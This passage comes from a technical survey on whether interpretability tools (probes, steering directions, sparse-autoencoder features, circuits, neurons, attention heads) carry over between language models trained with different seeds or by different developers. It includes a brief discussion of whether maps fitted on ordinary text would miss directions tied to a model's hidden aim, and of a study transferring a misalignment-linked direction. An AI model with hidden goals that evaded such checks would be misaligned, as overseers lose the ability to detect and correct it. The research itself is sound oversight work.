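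The correctness and sentiment tools are better evidence, because the texts added to those maps came without any sign of which answers were right or which reviews were positive. The team tried to build the same tools from the target's activations on these texts alone, using the direction in which the activations varied most. On ARC, this did worse than using no tool, while the carried tool recovered 88%. For sentiment, it was 22 points less accurate than the target's own probe, while the carried tool matched the probe. The source's direction contributed information about which of the target's many directions concerns correctness.

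### The coverage condition

Armstrong and colleagues explain these numbers with a condition on the texts used for fitting. Suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, plus noise:

y = xA + b + noise.

A researcher with unlimited data would recover A exactly. Ridge regression instead gives, on average, SA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX and the rows of X are the source's activations on the texts used for fitting, minus their average. S scales each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation of the activations along that direction. This factor is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary at all.

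A tool with direction δ in the source should become δA in the target, and the map turns it into δSA. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives the shrinking,

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

In a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, suppose the texts have s = 9 along the first axis and s = 0 along the second. A tool along (1, 0) keeps 0.9 of its length and points in the right direction after the transfer. A tool along (0, 1) vanishes. A tool along (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0), so c = 0.64, and if the two models have the same coordinates, the transferred direction is off by 45°. Adding texts that vary along the second axis fixes both failures, and these texts don't need labels.

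Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the carried tool and the right one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and grows if A shrinks the tool compared with the direction that A stretches most. In the best case, κ = 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an error of up to 28° and a coverage of 0.995 an error of up to 6°. Those were the average scores for the refusal direction with the map fitted on ordinary questions and with the one that included all the available requests. Arithmetic problems gave 0.46. Over 3,500 runs, those with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

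It is not enough for the map's texts to cover the right topic. They included 600 ARC questions, yet the ARC correctness direction recovered only 16%. That direction reads the model's state after a question and a candidate answer, while the map's texts contained only questions. Coverage is also a poor guide to which models correspond well. Among pairs with the same kind of map, it did not predict which had the higher recovery for refusal, because κ depends on the pair.

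The condition explains why earlier maps between models failed on subjects they weren't fitted on. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on each of nine kinds of text to predict the target model's middle-layer activations. On new texts of the same kind, a map explained 48% of the variation. On the other eight kinds, it did much worse than guessing the average. One map fitted on all nine kinds explained 47%, and a nonlinear map explained only about 5 percentage points more. So even when the data cover every kind of text tested, roughly half of the variation in one model's activations is not a simple function of the other's, and these models cannot differ only in coordinates. McCann does not report the corresponding figure for the Pythia twins.

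Coverage matters for twins too. Ridge regression shrinks a direction towards zero if the texts never varied along it, and a researcher can detect the problem by computing the coverage score. A Procrustes rotation has no such safeguard. It preserves lengths, so it maps an uncovered direction to an arbitrary one without shrinking it. If a model had an aim that ordinary text never triggered, a map fitted on ordinary text might get the directions involved in that aim wrong.

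According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed (2026) found a contrary result closer to that concern, using ridge regression to map a direction associated with misaligned behaviour across four model families. Adding the mapped direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions and directions at right angles to it had about as much effect, so the result gave no evidence that the map had carried anything specific. Poor coverage might be the cause, or misalignment may not correspond across families as neatly as refusal does. Armstrong and colleagues did not test misalignment, and the three tools they tested are all single directions, so the question remains open for SAE latents and circuits.

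### Models that explain their own features

Shared coordinates may also account for a finding that at first looks like self-knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the internals of a target model. The explainer model receives a direction from the target's residual stream, inserted where a word's vector would normally go, and must describe the kind of text that activates it. A direction that is active on "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC" should get a description such as "city names". The training examples were SAE latents that already had descriptions.

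Li and colleagues proposed that a model trained to explain itself does better than other models trained to explain it, and called this privileged access. They trained five models to explain Llama-3.1-8B: the model itself, its predecessor Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another developer. The table gives the scores out of 100. For unseen SAE latents, another language model judged how well each description agreed with the latent's existing description. For ordinary activations and for differences between two activations, the score measures how well the description predicts where the direction is active.

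| Explainer | Unseen SAE latents | Ordinary activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

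The target explained itself far better than Qwen3-8B or the 70-billion-parameter Llama explained it, most clearly on kinds of direction absent from training. It also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% of its final score on unseen latents, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

But the target's close relatives did about as well. Llama-3-8B matched the target on all three measures, and the instruction-tuned version matched it on unseen latents and fell slightly behind on the other two. Training changes the explainer's weights while the target stays fixed, so even the "self-explaining" model is a close relative of the target rather than the target itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term loosely.

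Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer's accuracy depends on how similar its activations are to the target's, and they found that accuracy rises with this similarity. The last two rows of the table support this. The 70-billion-parameter model has a wider residual stream, so it needs a linear map to take in the target's directions. In one version, the team trained a randomly initialized map along with the explainer. In the other, they first fitted the map on ordinary text to turn the target's activations into the explainer's own, which is nearly the method Armstrong and colleagues use to carry tools. Fitting the map first raised the score on unseen latents from 63.9 to 74.1, close to the target's 76.2, and nearly tripled the score on ordinary activations. A good part of the larger model's disadvantage therefore came from a difference in coordinates. The rest may come from what the linear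 map cannot carry, and it is still large on ordinary activations.

### The dispute over privileged access

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that several earlier experiments do not show privileged access. In one kind of experiment, meant to test whether a model can consult its own activations, researchers use the model's hidden activations to label sentences, show the model some of the labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers only on the initial vectors of the words, before any layer had processed them, and these did as well as the model or better. When they derived the labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

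They also re-examined experiments that test whether a model notices when someone adds a direction to its activations. They added a condition that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often reported an intervention there too. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting its source.

These criticisms apply only partly to the trained explainers, which Singh and colleagues did not test. An explainer describing a direction receives the vector and the layer number but no text from which to guess the answer. The objection from shared coordinates does apply, however. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter standard, proposed by Song and colleagues in 2025, under which a model has privileged access only if it does better than any method an outsider could use with no more compute. An outsider with a copy of Llama-3-8B can describe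 the target's unseen latents as well as the target can, so this part of the evidence fails the standard.

Coordinates cannot explain everything that Li and colleagues found, however. In another task, where the target was Qwen3-8B, the target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the answer would change without the hint. The explainer trained from Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and the one trained from Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Both explainers received the same text and no directions from the target, so there was nothing for a rotation to correct.

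The more likely reason is that the explainer still contains most of the target's weights and would answer the questions much as the target does. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility for an earlier experiment on models that predict their own behaviour, where the model may run the very computation it is supposed to describe. They accept this as privileged access but not as introspection in the stronger sense, which would require the model to represent its own states as such. If this explanation is right, the advantage would extend to siblings that give similar answers, and an explainer trained from one twin would lose some of its advantage on the other twin wherever the two answer differently.

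## Whether varying sparse-autoencoder dictionaries show varying networks

Much of what researchers know about features in language models, including the comparisons by Lan and colleagues and by McCann, comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is itself a small network trained from random starting weights, so it has its own seed. If a researcher trains one SAE on each of two networks with the same architecture and training data and gets different dictionaries, the difference may come from the networks, the SAE runs, or both.

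### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE takes an activation x from one place in a network and computes

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d.

Each latent has a row in the encoder E, its reading direction, and a column in the decoder D, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most of the encoder's results to zero, and the remaining values in z are the latents' activations. The constants e and d shift the encoder's results and the reconstruction, respectively. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 16,384 latents for activations with 768 dimensions.

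Training adjusts E, D, e and d to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The error alone would not make z sparse, and the two main variants achieve sparsity in different ways. The older one uses ReLU for σ and adds a penalty to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖z‖₁.

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations and α sets how strongly the loss penalizes that sum. Training drops latents that reduce the error by less than they add to the penalty, but the penalty also shrinks the activations of the latents that remain. If one latent should have activation 3 and α is 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 2.5, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Researchers also fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving its activations and doubling the length of its decoder directions.

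A TopK SAE needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest results and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the results 3, 0.4, 2.1 and 0.2 become 3, 0, 2.1 and 0. A third type, the JumpReLU SAE, learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets results below it to zero.

None of these losses compares a dictionary with a correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the loss has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. The starting weights influence which one a run reaches. Paulo and Belrose suspect that TopK makes this worse because the function is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the encoder can replace one of the k active latents with another.

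### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers must match the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, which totals 1.65.

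Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs paired the same two latents and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less). The cosines formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so most pairs were clearly above or below the threshold.

Other studies use looser rules for matching latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures for each pair of dictionaries: the average cosine similarity between a latent and its best match, the share of latents whose similarity to their best match exceeds 0.7, and the strict share that Paulo and Belrose use. In the first two, several latents can have the same match. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same rule.

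### One network, many dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for the decline levelled off above zero, so some latents would probably remain unmatched however many seeds they added.

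Many of these latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent from examples and tested whether the description predicted when the latent was active. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The cosine similarity between this latent and its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10, and the partner had a vague description about word fragments. A single SAE training run therefore misses features that a person would recognise.

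The overlap between seeds depends on how researchers set up the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls with larger dictionaries and higher k, and rises with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on Pythia 70M and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. About 64% were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most latents were almost never active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

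In each of these comparisons, all the SAEs were trained on the same network. Llama 3 8B had identical weights in both runs, but 70% of the latents from one SAE had no counterpart in the other. The 30% overlap measures how much SAEs vary between runs, and cannot by itself show that two networks differ. If a researcher trained one SAE on Llama 3 8B and another on an exact copy, and counted every unmatched latent as a difference between the models, they would wrongly conclude that most of the models' features differed.

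The opposite error is also possible, because SAEs with the same starting weights may agree for that reason alone. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to the success of a study that matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2. Shared starting weights may also have contributed to the matching decoders that McCann found.

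### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, again with the same data in the same order, and took one SAE as the reference. For each latent i they computed

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a decoder direction at cosine 0.7 or more) / 95.

They called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The average p̂ was about 0.75, and relatively few latents fell between these thresholds. This rule ignores the encoder, so the result does not contradict the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found with a stricter rule on a different model.

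The type of SAE changed these shares considerably:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variation explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least well. Longer training reduced the share of TopK latents that were unstable, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

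Unstable latents mattered less to the network. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar negations.

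Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of latents that recurred across SAE seeds fell sharply. The latents' descriptions still scored well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned, and recurrence across seeds is better evidence.

### Shared subspaces that each run divides differently

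An unstable latent may be missing from another dictionary because that dictionary covers the same region with different directions. Suppose one SAE has the latents (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔).

Each dictionary has three perpendicular directions, and both span the same space. No latent in the first has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in the second, so none match under the rule. Yet each dictionary reconstructs the activation (1, 1, 1) exactly as the sum of its three directions.

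Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents tend to occupy the same region in every run. A simple classifier that they trained to recognise unstable latents from the decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another SAE. The main directions of the region in one SAE also accounted for much of the variation among unstable latents in the others. But the region is large, with an effective number of dimensions that was 59% to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture 59% of a vector's squared length on average, so some of the agreement is expected by chance.

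To show that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, they built artificial data with known features. The features were 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to one plane, and each activation was the sum of eight of these directions. They trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in another SAE only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

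When exactly one unstable latent was active, Gerasimov and colleagues added its contribution back to the SAE's reconstruction error. The resulting vectors clustered around the true directions, and replacing the unstable latents with the cluster centres partly recovered the 20 lost directions. The method requires knowing how many directions to look for, which nobody knows for a real network.

The artificial model does not fully explain the low reappearance rate. If four latents were spaced evenly around a plane, every direction in it would be within 45° of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. The SAEs' latents must therefore have covered the plane unevenly or lain partly outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises in this way.

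Lim and colleagues had expected the same kind of ambiguity in crowded parts of a dictionary, where a run could learn any of many nearby directions. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. They found instead that crowded latents were more likely to recur than isolated ones. Given one stable and one unstable latent, they could pick out the stable one about 82% of the time from crowding alone, compared with 61% from activation frequency.

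They also checked whether crowded latents matched only because some direction was bound to be nearby. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the stable matches seem to be real. This result does not explain why the remaining latents fail to recur, and Gerasimov and colleagues' account may still be right for them.

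Combining runs can also reduce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

### What persists as dictionaries grow

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one true list of features, which they call atomic. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long fixed list. They prove that if the inputs combine these features freely enough, any smaller dictionary that still reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. For example, a dictionary that saves space with one entry for "tree beside a sidewalk" would have to describe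 a lone tree by combining that entry with another for "no sidewalk".

They also prove that a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers any feature i that satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes T(m) smaller, so more features qualify. On this theory, two seeds should agree on common features and may differ on rare ones.

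Peng and colleagues tested the theory on an embedding model from Google's Gemini family, which turns a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs of three sizes with two seeds each and matched decoder directions at a cosine of 0.7. They also counted persistent latents, those with a match in every larger SAE, up to the largest size of 131,072 latents.

| Latents | Matched in the other seed | Persistent, first seed | Persistent, second seed |
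|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 293 (57.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,979 (72.7%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 15,998 (48.8%) |

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched latents falls as the dictionary grows, and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. But the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 17,856, so the figures are also compatible with a growing common core and a tail of rarer latents that grows faster.

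Checking whether a latent persists in larger dictionaries can reveal problems that a comparison between seeds misses. At least 32% of the latents in the smallest SAE recurred with the other seed but had no match in at least one larger dictionary. Both small SAEs must have learned the same compromise. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a 4,096-latent SAE that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate latents for these subjects. A latent that recurs across seeds may therefore still be a mixture.

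The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because a latent in the smallest SAE had to have a match in eight larger SAEs, while a latent in the largest of the three needed one in only two. The two seeds had nearly equal numbers of persistent latents, but this does not show that the same features persisted in both. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the residual streams of language models.

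### Circuits found in one model also vary

A similar problem affects the search for circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task that induction heads can solve. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, and should predict D. The researchers used ACDC, a program that starts with every connection between a model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. It replaces the signal along one connection at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and removes the connection if the model's prediction barely changes.

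Makou and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC on three prompt samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band, new prompts | Overlap, different bands | Gap |
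|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for common and rare tokens overlapped by 0.366, only slightly less than two circuits for the same frequency band, which overlapped by 0.385. Nearly all of the difference therefore appears even when the kind of input stays the same, so the low overlap is weak evidence of two mechanisms. The remaining gap is small but statistically reliable, so the inputs do influence which connections ACDC selects.

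The connections that ACDC selected for only one band were useful for all of them. When Makou and colleagues added them to the connections common to every condition, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band where ACDC had found them. In the four larger models, connections shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team concluded that ACDC picks one of many subsets of connections that carry out the same computation.

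To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In these networks, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The method does not examine features inside a component, so the Pythia models could still treat rare tokens differently at that level.

### The within-network baseline

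A sound comparison of two networks has to measure how much the tool varies on each network alone and subtract that from the difference between them. Let A and A′ be two SAEs trained on the first network with different seeds, B and B′ two SAEs trained on the second, and s the share of features that two SAEs have in common. The difference attributable to the networks is

½[s(A, A′) + s(B, B′)] − s(A, B).

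If two SAEs trained on the same twin share 42% of their features and SAEs trained on different twins share 36%, the difference between the twins accounts for only 6 percentage points of the mismatch. Without the same-twin comparison, a researcher might attribute all 64 points of mismatch to the twins. If SAEs trained on different twins also share 42%, that is only weak evidence that the twins are the same, because the method could easily miss a difference when even SAEs trained on the same twin differ on most features.

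All the SAEs need the same size, sparsity and training data but different starting weights, and every comparison needs the same matching rule. Decoder directions from different networks are comparable only after a rotation, and a poorly fitted rotation would look like a difference between the networks. Researchers can avoid this by matching latents by their activity on the same texts, as long as they also do this for SAEs trained on the same network.

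Peng and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on a Gemini embedding model and another on an embedding model built from Llama. About 11,000 latents, or 8%, matched by activity. They tested a second seed only for smaller dictionaries and matched those by direction, so the 8% has no comparable baseline, and we can't tell how much of the other 92% comes from differences between the models.

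Stable latents, meaning those that reappear in at least 95% of the SAEs trained on one network, allow a sharper test. If a second network represented such a latent's feature in the same way, the chance that three independent SAEs trained on the second network would all miss it would be at most 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues studied had about 8,500 stable latents each, so chance would produce at most about one such case per SAE, and many more would suggest a real difference between the networks. For unstable latents, comparing the subspaces they span makes more sense than looking for individual matches.

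Some coarser measurements may vary less than the dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes training three SAEs on each of several networks that had been trained to solve physics equations. Matched latents from SAEs on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of causal localisation was stable across networks with different seeds.

For circuits, the baseline is the overlap between repeated searches in the same network, with new prompts each time. Makou and colleagues also checked whether a circuit found under one condition works under another. This check has no direct equivalent for twins, because both conditions in that study used the same heads, whereas a connection between two particular heads in one twin has no fixed counterpart in the other.

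## How closely the insides of twin language models match

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network itself, so researchers can compare them between twins without training an SAE, which would add its own variation. They can also compare the twins' outputs, which are probabilities for the next token. How similar the twins look depends on which of these researchers compare.

### Single neurons

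Gurnee and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, two sizes of an older language model, using five seeds of each. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text and correlated each neuron in one run with every neuron in the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will show some correlation by chance. To estimate how much, the team mixed the neurons of each layer with random weights and looked for the best match among these mixtures. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the layer, but none of them corresponds to a single neuron. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average, over the other runs, of

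maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ,

where ρᵢⱼ is its correlation with neuron j in the other run and ρ̄ᵢⱼ its correlation with mixture j. If a neuron's best matches correlate at 0.75 on average and the best mixtures at 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, and they acknowledge that no principle dictates this threshold.

By this standard, 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M were universal. A neuron's best correlation hardly depended on which twin it was compared with: the highest and lowest values across twins differed by 0.05 on average. This looks more like a small core of neurons that every run learns than random draws from a large common pool, which would have given a neuron a close match in some twins and none in others.

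Universal neurons are inactive on most text and strongly active on a few kinds of input, and most have a clear meaning. Some respond to a single letter of the alphabet (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), some respond when the previous token is a comma, and some respond to places in Canada or Japan.

The method can miss much of what twins have in common. It matches neurons one to one, so a feature counts as unmatched if one twin represents it with a single neuron and the other spreads it over five. Li and colleagues found this problem in image classifiers in 2015. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated features, and two neurons that share only one of these will correlate weakly. The 1% to 5% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what twins share. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most behaviour.

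Few neurons match one to one across the five GPT-2 medium twins, but the models agree much more in how their neurons affect the output. Some neurons raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower the probability of such a group. In all five models, the first kind becomes more common after the middle layers, and the second kind abruptly becomes more common than the first near the end.

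### Attention heads

An attention head's behaviour on a text is a table of numbers, with one row for each token and one column for each token it can read from. The rows and columns refer to the same words in every network, so researchers can compare these tables between twins without first finding a rotation. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to define a stability score for each head of one network, the anchor:

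1. Run a prompt through the anchor and a twin, take the table of the anchor's head and the table of a head in the same layer of the twin, write each as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the twin and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the twins.

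A score of 1 means that every twin has a head in the same layer that attends to exactly the same tokens. Unrelated heads also score above 0, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that twins have 70% in common. On a three-token prompt, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that always attends to the current one have a similarity of ⅓, because the first token can attend only to itself. Longer prompts reduce this overlap, but as Gurnee and colleagues note, heads often put all their attention on the first token of a text, which makes heads that do different things look alike.

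Bali and colleagues trained small GPT-style models with two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without feed-forward layers. They trained each design with two optimizers, Adam and AdamW, which are rules that turn errors into weight changes. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. This makes 24 configurations, and GPT-2 small with each optimizer brings the total to 26. The team trained 50 networks for each smaller configuration and five for each version of GPT-2 small, 1,210 in all.

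Attention heads in the first and last layers matched well, and those in the middle matched worst. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, trained with the Adam optimizer, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the best and worst layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match one in any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched one in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched one in a neighbouring layer. Scores also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, so the 0.70 score depends on prompt length.

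Part of the dip may arise because the score keeps only the best match in a layer, so it will be high wherever a layer's heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while middle-layer heads are the most distinct. A head in layer 1 may match well because almost any head in that layer would. Subtracting a chance level, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons, would show how much of the dip remains.

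Another doubt is that some heads in the models with up to eight layers may still have been forming when the team compared them. These models saw 2 billion tokens, fewer than the models of Olsson and colleagues needed to form induction heads. Incomplete training cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small saw 9 billion tokens and its least stable layer was also near the middle.

Weight decay made twins more alike. With AdamW, stability rose clearly in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them, while the quality of the models' predictions barely changed. Bali and colleagues suggest that large weights cause the instability, since layers whose heads had larger query weights tended to match less well, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.84 across the eight-layer configurations. How closely twins' heads match can thus depend on a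 training setting that hardly affects accuracy, so studies that use different settings may disagree about how alike twins are.

Bali and colleagues also tested whether the heads that fail to match are unimportant. They switched off each head of the anchor in turn and measured how much worse the network predicted text. In later layers, switching off the less stable heads tended to worsen predictions more. They suggest that the parts that matter most may be the hardest to find again in another run. This needs more evidence than they offer, because they describe the correlations within each layer as "small and somewhat noisy", and each correlation rests on only 8 to 16 heads.

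Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more alike across twins than the heads that feed into it. They measured this with CKA, which ignores rotations. However, the comparison is between two different scales, and untrained models can also have high CKA scores. With those caveats, the result fits McCann's view that twins' residual streams differ mainly by a rotation.

### The same job in a different layer

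A head with no match in the same layer of a twin model may have one in another layer. Trott's previous-token heads in the Pythia models may be an example, since their layer varied more between seeds than their timing did. Trott followed the strongest such head in each model over 16 checkpoints. The resulting curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures mostly reflect the timing of one event, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise once at about the same step will correlate strongly.

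Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a harder task, working out which meaning a word has in a sentence. "Lamb" is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the word's two meanings are in pairs of sentences like these. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between a model's vectors for the word in the two sentences. In Pythia 14M, this distance explained 15% of the variation in people's ratings, and in Pythia 410M it explained 52%.

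In the standard version of Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, and their attention rose as the model's performance did. When Rivière and Trott zeroed the weights that direct these heads' attention, the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original score than when they zeroed the corresponding weights in other heads in that layer.

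They then repeated the first part of the analysis on nine seeds of Pythia 14M. In every seed, the model's performance jumped at similar points in training, and the attention of the key head changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But that head formed in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Unlike the order of heads within a layer, this difference matters, because a head in layer 3 can pass information to a head in layer 4 but not the reverse. Any two of these twins have roughly an even chance of forming the head in different layers, so a researcher who reads the activations after layer 3 would sometimes find the head's result and sometimes find that the network hadn't computed it yet.

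The two studies are probably not independent evidence. One of the two heads that Rivière and Trott identified seems to attend to whatever comes just before the ambiguous word. Given "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". Trott's previous-token heads in Pythia 14M were split between the same two layers, so both papers may describe the same heads. Neither paper removed the heads in every seed to test what they do.

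### Output probabilities

Even if twins do a job in different places, they may still make the same predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a text that has reached a given point, let p(s) be the probability that one twin gives to the next token s, and q(s) the probability that the other gives. The divergence is

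Σₛ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

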